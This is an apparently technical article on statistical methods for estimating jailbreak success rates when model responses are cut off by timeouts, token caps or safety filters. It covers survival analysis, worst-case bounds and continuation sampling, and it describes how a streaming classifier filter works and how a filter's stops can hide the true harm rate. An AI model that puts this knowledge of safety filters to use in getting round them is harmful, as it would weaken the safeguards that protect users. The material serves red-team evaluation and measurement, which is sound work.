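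It is unclear how common this problem is. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) tested a harm predictor at different points in responses from three data sets and found that its calibration was broadly stable from the first quarter to the last. On one of the data sets, HH-RLHF, calibration was also similar for short and long responses. Poor calibration on long responses is therefore unproven but worth checking for. Calibration may be less reliable under jailbreak attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work which found that guard models tend to be overconfident, and that their calibration gets worse under these attacks and on responses from unfamiliar models.

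An evaluator can check calibration on finished responses. For a cut-off at token 500, the evaluator takes the finished responses that were still running and harmless at that point, hides everything after token 500, and compares the predictions with the known outcomes. In the worked example, 40% of such responses turned harmful, while 27.5% of all finished responses were harmful. A predictor that gave the interrupted responses an average harm probability of 27.5% would reproduce the complete-case rate and so make the same error as dropping them.

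This check works when timeouts cut off some long responses but not others. It fails when every response has the same length cap, because no response in the data continues past it. The evaluator then has to rely on predictions from other data or resume some of the responses to see how they end.

Comparing models requires checking the predictor on each one separately. A predictor can be right on average across ten models but overestimate harmfulness for one and underestimate it for another, which could reverse their ranking. A defence that adds a safety preamble could cause the same problem. If a predictor has learned that warnings usually lead to refusals, it will give low probabilities of harm to fragments that end inside the preamble, and the defence will look effective even if the model goes on to comply.

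## How do survival methods correct for cut-offs unrelated to harm?

Survival methods correct for timeouts by using uninterrupted responses to estimate how often the interrupted ones would have turned harmful. A timeout stops only some of the responses that reach a given length, so the evaluator can observe how often the rest turn harmful. The evaluator doesn't need to predict how any single response would have ended. In the worked example of 1,000 responses, this method gives the true rate of 30%, while dropping the interrupted responses gives 27.5% and counting them as safe gives 22%.

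Statisticians developed these methods for patients and machine parts, and no study appears to have applied them to the token at which harm begins. A related model for fraud, *SAFE* (Zheng, Yuan and Wu, 2019), reads a user's actions in order and estimates, after each one, the risk that the platform will suspend the account. Suspension is its only kind of event, and it treats every user who was still active as censored. A version for text would need a second kind of event, the safe ending.

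### Two hazards for each response

At any step, a response that is still running and harmless can continue, turn harmful, end safely or be cut off by something outside the model. Turning harmful and ending safely are competing events, like death in hospital and discharge alive in *Evaluating mortality in intensive care units*.

A hazard is the chance of an event at a given step among the cases that have reached that step without any event. Wang and colleagues define it as a rate, because time is continuous in their formulas. Tokens come in whole numbers, so here it is an ordinary probability. Let $n_j$ be the number of responses that are running and harmless at the start of step $j$. If $d_j$ of them turn harmful during the step and $s_j$ end safely, the two estimated hazards are

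$$\hat\lambda_j = \frac{d_j}{n_j} \quad\text{(harm)}, \qquad \hat\mu_j = \frac{s_j}{n_j} \quad\text{(safe ending)}$$

The $n_j$ responses are called the risk set. A response that times out at token 500 stays in the risk set for every step up to token 500 and then leaves it, so it counts in full, but only for the text the model wrote.

A step can be one token or a block of several hundred. With blocks, the judge needs to read each response only at the end of each block, which limits false alarms from repeated checking. But if timeouts fall in the middle of a long block, the evaluator doesn't know how many of the interrupted responses were at risk for most of it. In *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958), Kaplan and Meier described the common compromise of subtracting half the interrupted cases from $n_j$, the number at risk. They also treated an event as happening before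 a loss recorded at the same time, so a response counts as harmful if its harmful content is complete at the token where the timeout occurs.

In the worked example, all the timeouts fall at the end of a block, so the hazards follow directly from the counts.

| Tokens | Running at the start | Turn harmful | End safely | Harm hazard | Safe-ending hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
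| 501 to 1,000 | 400 | 80 | 120 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| After 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The harm hazard rises from 10% to 40%. Quick refusals leave the risk set in the first block, so the later blocks may contain mostly responses in which the model was already likely to comply. The rise therefore does not mean that the model becomes more dangerous as it writes.

### From hazards to a rate

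A response can turn harmful in the third block only if it is still running when that block begins. If nothing cut responses off, the chance of still running and being harmless at the start of step $j$ would be the product of the chances of continuing through each earlier step. Multiplying that by the harm hazard gives the share of all responses that turn harmful in step $j$, and adding up the steps gives the cumulative incidence:

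$$\hat U_j = \prod_{k<j}\big(1-\hat\lambda_k-\hat\mu_k\big), \qquad \hat F(t) = \sum_{j \le t} \hat U_j\,\hat\lambda_j$$

In the example, half the responses turn harmful or end safely in the first block, so $\hat U_2$ is 0.50. Only 400 of the 1,000 responses were actually running at token 501, because timeouts had removed 100. Half of those 400 then reached an outcome, so $\hat U_3$ is 0.25. The estimate is

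$$1 \times 0.10 + 0.50 \times 0.20 + 0.25 \times 0.40 = 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 30.0\%$$

The same sum with the safe-ending hazards gives 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 70%. The two totals add up to 100%, as they should when the last responses have all reached an outcome.

This is the Aalen–Johansen estimate. Aalen and Johansen (1978), in *An Empirical Transition Matrix for Non-homogeneous Markov Chains Based on Censored Observations*, derived it for any process that moves between a finite number of states. Their method writes the chances of moving between states at each step as a matrix and multiplies the matrices together. With the states "running", "harmful" and "ended safely", in that order, the example becomes

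$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.1&0.4\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.2&0.3\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0.4&0.6\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.3&0.7\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The top row of the result gives the final shares. The second row of each matrix means that a harmful response stays harmful. If verdicts can reverse, the same calculation works with moves out of the harmful state included, as long as the next move depends only on the current state and the number of tokens so far.

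A simpler way to handle verdicts on the whole response is to define the event as the response's natural end and label each ending harmful or safe by the final verdict. Jiang and colleagues did much the same with right and wrong answers in mathematics. The formula is unchanged, and the judge reads only finished responses. However, the estimate is less precise because a cut-off response counts only as unfinished, even if it contains obvious harm.

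When the evaluator records where harm begins, the estimate gives the probability of harm within every length. In the example, that probability is 10% within 500 tokens and 20% within 1,000 tokens, and the unsafe completion probability is 30%. The evaluator could then compare two evaluations with caps of 150 and 512 tokens by their probabilities of harm within 150 tokens, without running either model again.

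Aalen and Johansen's method allows observation to stop in "almost arbitrary ways" that depend on the past, as long as they depend only on the recorded history of states. For example, an evaluator who runs all 1,000 responses in parallel could stop the whole run after the 200th harmful one. The method also allows timeouts to become more likely as responses get longer. But the recorded history doesn't include the text itself. If timeouts affect responses containing code more often, and those responses are also more likely to turn harmful, accounting for length alone won't correct the rate.

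### The error of treating safe endings as censored

Most survival software asks only for a time and whether the event occurred, so an evaluator might enter a safe ending as censored. The software then computes the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which has only one hazard:

$$1 - \prod_{j}\big(1-\hat\lambda_j\big) = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 = 56.8\%$$

This is almost twice the true rate of 30%, and higher than the rate for these 1,000 responses could possibly be. Even if all 200 interrupted responses had turned harmful, the rate would have been 42%.

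The 56.8% is the share of responses that would turn harmful by the end of the last block if no response could end safely. The 580 responses that did end safely would instead continue, with the same harm hazard as the responses still running. For example, a refusal that ended at token 40 would have a 20% chance of turning harmful between tokens 501 and 1,000, and a 40% chance in the next block, if it was still harmless at the start of each block. The remaining 43.2% of responses would be harmless but still running. Adding more blocks with any harm in them would raise the 56.8% towards 100%.

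The Kaplan-Meier method works well for death from any cause, since everyone eventually dies. Kaplan and Meier noted that it could also estimate survival from one category of event "in the absence of the others", provided the categories are independent. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* explains why nobody can check whether they are independent. If a cancer patient dies when the disease returns, there is no later date on which the treatment would have killed that patient. Similarly, a response that has ended safely has no later token at which it would have turned harmful.

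The imaginary world is also ambiguous. *Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) discusses survival in a world without deaths from lung cancer. If a new chemotherapy had removed those deaths, deaths from other causes might continue as before, but if people had stopped smoking, heart disease would fall too. An evaluator could likewise prevent a language model from ending safely in several ways, such as blocking the stop token, so that the model had to keep writing after a refusal, or editing the weights to remove refusals. These two methods would probably give different rates of harm, and neither rate has to match 56.8%.

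Medical researchers often make this mistake. Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 studies in leading medical journals, all of patients likely to face competing events. They found problems with competing events in 35, and 24 of those used Kaplan–Meier estimates where a competing event was present. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues, 2021) measured the error in 17 drug trials with 186 types of side effect. On average, the Kaplan–Meier figure was about 1.2 times the Aalen–Johansen figure. The simple proportion, which counts censored patients as having no side effect, was off by less than 5% on average.

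Ignoring censoring led to smaller errors than using Kaplan–Meier, even though Kaplan–Meier was designed to handle censoring. Stegherr and colleagues found that the errors depended mainly on how many patients were censored and how many had competing events. The simple proportion equals the Aalen–Johansen estimate when there is no censoring, and Kaplan–Meier equals it when there are no competing events. In a jailbreak evaluation, safe endings are competing events, and there are usually many of them. If few responses are cut off, counting the cut-off responses as safe is therefore likely to be much more accurate than using Kaplan–Meier.

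Which events count as competing events depends on the quantity the evaluator wants to estimate. In the drug trials, Stegherr and colleagues counted leaving because of the disease or the treatment as a competing event, not as censoring. Similarly, a filter stop before any harm counts as a safe ending if the evaluator is estimating delivered harm, but as a cut-off if the evaluator is estimating the unsafe completion probability.

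### Why hazards alone can mislead

Reporting the hazards as well as the final rate can help to explain why two models differ, but comparing hazards is not the same as comparing rates. Koller and colleagues show this with a hypothetical trial. Under a placebo, the hazard of death from the disease is 1 and the hazard of death from other causes is 0.5. A treatment halves the first and leaves the second alone. With constant hazards, the share of patients who eventually have event 1 rather than event 2 is

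$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}$$

The share who die of the disease therefore falls from two-thirds to a half, and the share who die of other causes rises from a third to a half. The treatment has no effect on the other causes, but more patients live long enough to die of them.

Harm hazards can also change confusingly when only the style of the safe responses changes. Without timeouts, 500 of the 1,000 responses in the example would be running and harmless at token 501. By token 1,000, 100 of those would turn harmful and 150 would end safely. Suppose the developer makes those 150 safe responses concise enough to end before token 500. Only 350 responses then reach the second block, and 100 of them turn harmful. The harm hazard in that block rises from 20% to 29%, although the same responses are harmful and the overall rate is still 30%. An evaluator comparing the two versions' harm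 hazards could conclude that shorter safe responses had made the model more dangerous.

### Weighting the responses that remain

Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting is another way to get the same 30%. It gives each response with a known outcome a weight of 1 divided by its chance of avoiding a cut-off until its outcome was known. A response with a 40% chance counts as 2.5 responses, because it represents itself and the similar responses that timeouts removed.

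In the example, no response could time out before the end of the first block, so an outcome there has a weight of 1. At token 500, 500 responses were still running and timeouts stopped 100, so the chance of getting through was 0.8. At token 1,000, timeouts stopped 100 of the remaining 200, which brings the chance of getting through both down to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If $\hat G(T_i)$ is this chance for a response that turned harmful at token $T_i$, the estimate is

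$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{harmful}}\frac{1}{\hat G(T_i)} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}\left(\frac{100}{1}+\frac{80}{0.8}+\frac{40}{0.4}\right) = \frac{300}{1{,}000} = 30\%$$

The safe endings get the same weights and add up to 400 + 150 + 150 = 700, so the 800 finished responses together count as 1,000.

The statistician Bradley Efron described an equivalent procedure called redistribution to the right. Each response starts with a weight of 1. At token 500, the 100 interrupted responses pass their weight equally to the 400 still running, so each of those counts as 1.25. At token 1,000, another 100 responses stop, and their combined weight of 125 passes to the last 100, which then count as 2.5 each.

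Dropping the interrupted responses also weights the finished ones, but it gives each of the 800 the same weight, 1.25, whether it ended at token 30 or token 3,000.

### When length is not enough

Weights that depend only on length offer no advantage over the Aalen–Johansen estimate. Weighting becomes useful when a covariate (any recorded feature of the case) other than length affects both the chance of a cut-off and the chance of harm, and every such covariate needs to be included in the weights. Satten, Datta and Robins (2001) designed a weighted estimator for this situation in *Estimating the marginal survival function in the presence of time dependent covariates*.

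Suppose 1,000 responses are still running at token 500, and all are harmless so far. Half answer requests for code, which are handled by a slower server, and half answer requests for prose. Timeouts stop 80% of the code responses and 20% of the prose responses. If every response could finish, 60% of the code responses and 20% of the prose responses would turn harmful, so the true rate is 40%.

| | Code | Prose | Both |
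|---|---|---|---|
| Running at token 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Finish without a timeout | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Turn harmful among those | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Weight by type of request | 5 | 1.25 | |
| Weighted number harmful | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Weights based on length alone would be the same for all these responses. Half of the responses finished, so each finished response would count as two, and the estimate would be 280 harmful responses out of 1,000, or 28%. Weighting code and prose separately gives the correct estimate of 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. Averaging separate Aalen–Johansen estimates for code and prose in proportion to their numbers would also give 40%.

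Splitting the data like this becomes impractical with many covariates. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* describes the usual alternative, a logistic regression that predicts the chance of censoring at each clinic visit. For text, the regression would have one row for each response in each block of tokens and would predict whether a timeout stopped the response in that block. The evaluator would multiply a response's predicted chances of getting through each block and use 1 divided by the product as its weight.

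Some covariates are fixed from the start, such as the prompt, the attack method and the model. Models generate tokens at different speeds, so a 60-second timeout cuts them off at different lengths. The simplest solution is to estimate the weights separately for each model. Other covariates change as the response grows. If the model uses tools, each call takes time and makes a timeout more likely, and responses with many calls may also be more harmful. A guard model's harm score for the text so far could also be a useful covariate, because it summarises many features of the text in one number. Leaving out a covariate that affects only the timeouts, such as random server slowdowns, does not bias the estimate.

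In *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial*, Robins and Finkelstein (2000) analyzed a trial in which a large fraction of the patients had switched to the other treatment or stopped treatment. They treated each of these patients as censored at the first switch or stop, then weighted the remaining patients using time-varying prognostic factors recorded during the trial. They found evidence that one of the drugs, Bactrim, improved survival. Their case is harder than a random timeout because patients may switch drugs when their health changes.

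Weighting corrects only for what the evaluator recorded. It assumes that among responses with the same length and covariates, cut-offs are unrelated to later harm. Kaplan and Meier showed that this assumption can never be refuted from the times and outcomes alone, because some model with independent events and losses always fits them. Evaluators can still test the features they recorded. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* recommends first finding which features predict censoring, then checking whether those features also predict the outcome. For example, if responses to code requests time out more often and also turn harmful more often, the weights should account for request type.

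Every kind of response also needs some chance of finishing. If timeouts had stopped all 500 code responses, their weight would be 1 divided by 0, and there would be no finished code responses to apply it to. If the chance is very small, the estimate depends heavily on a few responses. For example, if only five code responses had finished, each would count as 100, and one changed verdict would move the overall rate by 10 percentage points.

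### Confidence intervals and repeated prompts

Correcting for cut-offs makes the estimate less biased but less certain. In the worked example, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26.5% to 33.5%, if the responses are independent. If all 1,000 responses had finished, the interval would be 27.2% to 32.8%. Kaplan and Meier express this loss of precision as an effective sample size, the number of complete cases that would give the same precision. Here it is about 667, which is less than the 800 responses that finished. Almost half of the variance comes from the 100 responses that ran past token 1,000, because each carries a large weight.

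Responses to the same prompt are usually not independent. If a model complies with a request once, it is likely to comply again. A standard approximation for this effect uses the number of responses per prompt, $m$, and the correlation between outcomes on the same prompt, $\rho$. The variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose 1,000 finished responses come from 50 prompts with 20 responses each, and the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.3. The variance is then 6.7 times larger than it would be for independent responses, so the sample is as informative as about 149 independent responses. The 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 30% widens from 27.2–32.8% to 22.6–37.4%. Sampling more responses from the same 50 prompts would narrow it only slightly.

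A bootstrap can account for both the repeated prompts and the weights. Hartman and Richards (2026), in *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models*, describe a version in which the analyst draws patients at random with replacement, recalculates the weights, refits the model and repeats this many times. In a jailbreak evaluation, the evaluator should draw whole prompts, each with all of its responses, because drawing single responses would treat them as independent. The middle 95% of the resulting rates gives the interval. To compare two models on the same prompts, the evaluator should use each draw for both models and record the difference between their rates. Hartman and Richards also cite work showing that uncertainty in the weights usually makes little difference to the standard error, so the choice between drawing prompts and drawing single responses probably matters more.

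Drawing prompts is right if the prompts are a sample from a wider range of possible attacks. If the evaluator cares only about these 50 prompts, the uncertainty comes from the random sampling of tokens, so the evaluator should keep all 50 and draw from the responses to each one.

The evaluator should pool the responses from all prompts before estimating the hazards, and use covariates to allow for differences between prompts, rather than average a separate Aalen–Johansen estimate for each prompt. Kaplan and Meier warn that averaging survival estimates from very small samples causes bias. With one response per prompt, the estimate is 1 for a harmful response, 0 for a safe one and undefined for an interrupted one. The average of the defined values in the example is 220 out of 800, or 27.5%, which is the same as the complete-case rate.

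### What one fixed cap leaves unknown

These corrections all need some responses to continue past the point where others were cut off, but under a shared token cap, none do. If every response in the example had a 500-token cap and there were no timeouts, the record would contain 100 harmful responses, 400 safe endings and 500 cut-offs. The proportion harmful within 500 tokens would then be 10%, with no correction needed because no response was cut off earlier. The Aalen–Johansen estimate at token 500 would also be 10%.

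After token 500, the risk set is empty, so the harm hazard (0/0) and the weights (1/0) are undefined. The unsafe completion probability could be anything from 10%, if all the capped responses would have ended safely, to 60%, if they would all have turned harmful. A larger sample would not narrow this range. An evaluator who reads the last value of the cumulative incidence curve as the final rate counts every capped response as safe.

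Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, state the limit formally. Even if cut-offs are unrelated to the event given the covariates, data can identify the distribution of event times only at times $t$ for which

$$P(C > t \mid X = x) > 0$$

There must be some chance of observing a case with covariates $x$ beyond $t$. A fixed cap merges all later event times into one outcome, "later than the cap". Two forecasts that agree up to the cap and disagree completely afterwards would get the same score. With a 500-token cap, so would two models that behave identically in the first 500 tokens. For text, "later than the cap" also includes responses that never turn harmful.

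Survival methods therefore cannot show whether the hypothetical defence, which only adds a 150-token preamble, prevents any harm. With a 200-token cap, the final harm rate could be 24–30% without the defence and 10–40% with it, and these ranges overlap.

Varying the cap solves the problem. Kaplan and Meier give an example with 100 items tested for two years and 1,000 tested for one. In the first group, 30 items survived one year and 15 survived two. In the second, 250 survived the year. The first group alone gives a two-year survival rate of 15%. Both groups together give a one-year rate of 280 out of 1,100, or 25.5%. Half of the first group's one-year survivors lasted another year, so the two-year rate is half of 25.5%, or 12.7%. Dropping the 250 items that were still surviving when their test ended would have left 15 out of 850, or 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call absurd.

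An evaluator could do the same by giving a random 100 of the 1,000 responses a much longer cap. On average, 50 of these would still be running and harmless at token 500, and 20 of those 50 would turn harmful later. The estimate is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 30%, with a 95% interval of about 23% to 37% if responses are independent. Using only the 100 long responses would widen the interval to about 21% to 39%, because the short responses add data on the first 500 tokens. Since the evaluator assigns the caps at random, they are unrelated to harm, which nobody can guarantee for timeouts.

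If the evaluator has already capped every response, resuming a random subset has the same effect. Kaplan and Meier showed that following even one randomly chosen survivor until its event occurs removes the bias, although an estimate based on one case would be very imprecise.

Without any longer responses, the evaluator has to make an assumption about the text after the cap, such as that the hazards stay constant. In the first 500 tokens of the example, harm accounts for 0.10 of the combined hazard of 0.50, so the formula for constant hazards gives a final rate of 20%, which is 10 points too low. With a 1,000-token cap, the evaluator could instead extend the hazards from the second block, where harm is 40% of the combined hazard. The estimate would then be 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 30%. This happens to be correct because harm is also 40% of the combined hazard after token 1,000, but the evaluator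 could not have learned that from the text before the cap.

Stegherr and colleagues found that assuming constant hazards caused little error in their drug trials, as long as the calculation included competing events. However, they compared estimates within the follow-up period, so their result doesn't support extending hazards beyond a token cap.

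## What can be estimated when harm itself causes the cut-off?

Survival methods give the right rate when timeouts strike at random among responses of the same length. A safety filter does not strike at random. It stops a response because the text looks likely to be harmful, so the responses it stops are riskier than those it lets through. An evaluator who applies survival methods anyway will understate the unsafe completion probability, and nothing in the log will show the error. The evaluator can instead report the full range of possible rates, show how the result depends on an assumption about the stopped responses, or resume a random sample of them with the filter off. (Delivered harm doesn't have this problem, because a filter stop is then part of the product under test.)

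### How a filter biases the estimate

According to *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard*, censoring is non-informative if knowing when observation stopped gives no additional information about the case's future. When a filter stops an output because of harm, the timing of the stop gives information about how the output would have continued, so the censoring is informative.

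Suppose a filter, rather than a timeout, had stopped the 200 interrupted responses in the worked example. The log still contains 220 harmful responses, 580 safe endings and 200 responses that stopped with no harm so far. But 120 of the 200 would have turned harmful if allowed to finish, instead of 80, because the filter stopped the riskier ones. The true rate is 340 out of 1,000, or 34%. The Aalen–Johansen estimate is still 30%, because it uses only the counts in the log and assumes that the stopped responses resemble the other long ones.

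The error grows as the filter catches more of the harmful responses. Suppose 300 of 1,000 responses would turn harmful, and a filter stops 90% of those before the harm begins and 5% of the 700 harmless ones. The log then contains 30 harmful responses, 665 safe endings and 305 filter stops. Dropping the stopped responses gives 30 out of 695, or 4.3%, compared with a true rate of 30%. If every stop comes before any response has ended, the Aalen–Johansen estimate is also 4.3%.

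Weighting finished responses by the filter's own harm score would work if some high-scoring responses finished, since the score explains why the filter stopped some responses and not others. But a filter with a fixed threshold stops every response that scores above the threshold, which leaves no finished high-scoring responses to weight.

Harmful content can also cause a judge to withhold a score. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that their grading model declined to grade some responses, mostly where attacks had succeeded. Scoring the ungraded responses as safe would have understated attack success.

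### A filter in use

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic built to guard its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, also reads the exchange. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier a weight of 0.45. Once the filter flags an exchange, it blocks all later text.

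Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. A set of jailbreak prompts on these subjects would presumably trigger it far more often, so a cut-off rate that is negligible among ordinary users may not be negligible in an evaluation.

The training method affects when such a filter stops a response. Cunningham and colleagues had labels only for whole exchanges, but the same harmless opening can lead to a harmful answer or a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout that opening. Their method gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and react only when harm appears. It also averages scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token does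 not trigger a flag.

A filter trained this way should often stop a response after harm has begun, and a judge can then label the response harmful from the partial text. The missing outcomes come from responses stopped with no visible harm. Some of these stops are false alarms, and others cut off text that was leading up to harm.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested classifiers on about 7,000 saved exchanges from people hired to attack the system. They graded each response in full but counted the attack as defended if the classifier flagged it at any point. They acknowledge in a footnote that this may underestimate the attack success rate. One likely reason is that a user could have received harmful text before the flag. Because the saved responses are complete, however, an evaluator can run a filter over them and count how many of the flagged responses were harmful.

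An outside tester sees less, but Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a details field that accompanies the stop reason with a category and an explanation. Customers also still receive usage figures and pay for the output tokens up to the stop, according to Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*. From those figures, a tester can tell at which token the filter acted, even if a script has discarded the text.

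### Why the log cannot reveal the bias

Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved a more general version of Kaplan and Meier's point that the data cannot refute independence. When there are several possible causes of failure, each has its own hypothetical failure time, but the analyst sees only the earliest time and its cause. Tsiatis distinguished crude probabilities, which describe what happens when all the causes operate together, from net probabilities, which describe what would happen if only one did. The crude probabilities do not determine the net ones unless the analyst assumes that the failure times are independent, which the observed data cannot verify. Tsiatis used an example to show that results based on this assumption "may have no resemblance to reality".

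For a filtered model, the log gives the crude probability of harm, meaning harm that begins before the filter acts. The unsafe completion probability is a net probability, meaning the probability of harm if there were no filter. Suppose two models both produce the log in the worked example, but 80 of the 200 stopped responses would have turned harmful with one model and 180 with the other. Their true unsafe completion probabilities are 30% and 40%, but an evaluator could not tell the models apart by collecting more filtered responses.

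Statistical Horizons' *For causal analysis of competing risks* makes the same point and adds that the danger arises when the investigator doesn't control the censoring times. An evaluator controls the token cap but usually doesn't control a provider's filter.

Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, found conditions under which the theorem does not apply when covariates are available. Their result covers proportional hazards models, in which a covariate multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every time, and accelerated failure time models, in which it stretches or shrinks the time scale. Under proportional hazards, an evaluator would have to assume, for example, that translating a request into Zulu multiplies the hazard of harm by the same factor at token 10 as at token 1,000. Evaluators have little reason to expect this, because refusals tend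 to come early in a response.

### Worst-case bounds

Worst-case bounds require no assumption about the filter. The lower bound counts every stopped response as safe, and the upper bound counts every one as harmful. In the worked example, the bounds are 22% and 42%. The gap between them equals the share of responses that were cut off, 20 percentage points, and collecting more responses does not narrow it. If the responses are independent, extending each end by its usual 95% margin to account for chance variation gives a range of 19.4% to 45.1%.

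The range of possible harm rates depends on the response length considered. No response stopped before token 500, so the rate of harm within 500 tokens is exactly 10% in this sample. Within 1,000 tokens, the rate is between 18% and 28%, because the 100 responses stopped at token 500 might have turned harmful by then. In the better-filter example, the bounds are 3% and 33.5%. They are wide, but they include the true rate of 30%, which is far above the 4.3% estimate.

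The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification, and set it out in a 2003 book. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) cites Manski's work as a classical source and applies the idea to language services that return probabilities for only some of the possible answers. The method keeps every set of probabilities that fits the returned ones, without guessing how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers.

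Two other papers from 2026 use worst-case bounds for missing model outputs. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know when to act on a request, ask a question or propose relaxing a constraint. After several rounds of retries, 185 of the 8,640 responses from the open model GPT-OSS-120B were still truncated. Its accuracy was 83.46% with those counted as wrong and 85.60% with them counted as right. Dropping them gave 85.29%, which is probably too high because 149 of the 185 came from the largest of three problem sizes.

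Responses had both the right decision and acceptable content in 32.57% to 34.71% of tasks. Even the upper bound was far below the model's accuracy, so Li and colleagues could still rule out truncation as the explanation for the gap. The bounds were further apart when success required two matched answers to be right (3.33 points, compared with 2.14 for single answers), because one missing answer can leave the whole pair undecided.

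*Semantic Apertures* (Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou, 2026) applies the same rule to failed calls in a 500-image recognition test. If a model gets $k$ images right and $u$ calls fail, its accuracy lies between $k/500$ and $(k+u)/500$. Both models in the test returned scorable responses to every query for 498 of the images, so the range for any one query is at most 0.4 percentage points wide.

These ranges are narrow because few outputs were missing. If a filter stops 60% of the responses in a jailbreak test, the bounds are 60 percentage points apart and may be too wide to support a conclusion.

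*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) narrows the range of possible values by using a language model's imperfect measurements of the outcomes, which are available even where the outcomes are missing. In an experiment with partly simulated customer service data, this reduced the average width of the range by about 89%. Such methods, called shadow-variable methods, assume that among cases with the same outcome, the measurement is unrelated to whether the outcome is missing. A guard model's score for the partial text would probably violate that assumption, because the filter reads the same text. If two responses would both have ended safely, the filter is more likely to have stopped the one that looks worse, and the guard model is also likely to give that one the higher score.

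### A curve over the unknown share

An evaluator who finds the bounds too wide can plot the rate against $b$, the share of stopped responses that would have turned harmful. In the worked example, this is a straight line:

$$p(b) = 0.22 + 0.20\,b$$

The methods described so far each correspond to one point on it.

| Assumption about the 200 stopped responses | $b$ | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All would have ended safely | 0% | 22.0% |
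| They resemble all finished responses | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| They resemble other long responses (survival methods) | 40% | 30.0% |
| The filter picked out riskier responses | 60% | 34.0% |
| All would have turned harmful | 100% | 42.0% |

Statisticians often express such an assumption as an odds ratio. Moving from 40% to 60% means assuming that the stopped responses' odds of turning harmful were 2.25 times what survival methods estimate.

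The most useful number on the curve is the value of $b$ at which a conclusion changes. Suppose a company will release a model only if its unsafe completion probability is below some limit $c$. With $r$ again as the cut-off share and $a$ as the harmful share among finished responses, the conclusion changes at

$$b^{*} = \frac{c-(1-r)\,a}{r}$$

With a limit of 35%, $b^{*}$ is 65%. A reader who thinks the filter is right about two-thirds of the time or more should not accept that the model is below the limit. With a limit of 45%, $b^{*}$ is above 100%, so the model passes no matter what the stopped responses would have contained.

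A comparison of two models can depend on what share of each model's stopped responses would have turned harmful. Suppose model A has the log above, while model B has 26% visibly harmful responses and 5% stopped ones. Model A is safer if fewer than 20% of its stopped responses would have turned harmful, and model B is safer if more than 45% of model A's would have. Between those values, the ranking also depends on how many of model B's stopped responses would have turned harmful.

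A filter's published accuracy is only a rough guide to $b$. The better filter described earlier stops 270 harmful responses and 35 harmless ones, so $b$ is 89%. Suppose an attack would make only 30 of 1,000 responses harmful. With the same detection and false alarm rates, the filter stops 27 harmful responses and about 48 harmless ones, so $b$ is 36%. To choose the right value of $b$, the evaluator would need to know how often the attack works, which is what the evaluation is supposed to find out.

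### Resuming a random sample

A continuation sample lets evaluators measure $b$ instead of making an assumption about it. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed the method in 1946 for postal surveys, which many people never answer. They suggested interviewing a random sample of the nonrespondents in person and weighting each interview to represent several missing replies. No published jailbreak study appears to have applied this method to stopped responses.

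Suppose the evaluator draws 50 of the 200 stopped responses at random and resumes them with the filter off. If 30 of the 50 end up harmful, the estimate of $b$ is 60%. Each resumed response stands for four stopped ones, so the estimated rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{220 + 4\times 30}{1{,}000} = 34\%$$

The estimate does not depend on why the filter stopped these responses, because the evaluator chose at random which ones to resume.

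Its variance has two parts. One is the uncertainty that would remain if the evaluator resumed every stopped response, and the other comes from resuming only $m$ of the $M$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{N} + r^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{m}\Big(1-\frac{m}{M}\Big)$$

With 50 responses resumed, the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points and the 95% interval is about 30.2% to 37.8%, if the 1,000 responses are independent. The interval would be wider if the sample included repeated responses to the same prompts.

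| Responses resumed, out of 200 | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 points | ±6.6 points |
| 25 | 2.4 points | ±4.6 points |
| 50 | 1.9 points | ±3.8 points |
| 100 | 1.7 points | ±3.2 points |
| 200 | 1.5 points | ±2.9 points |

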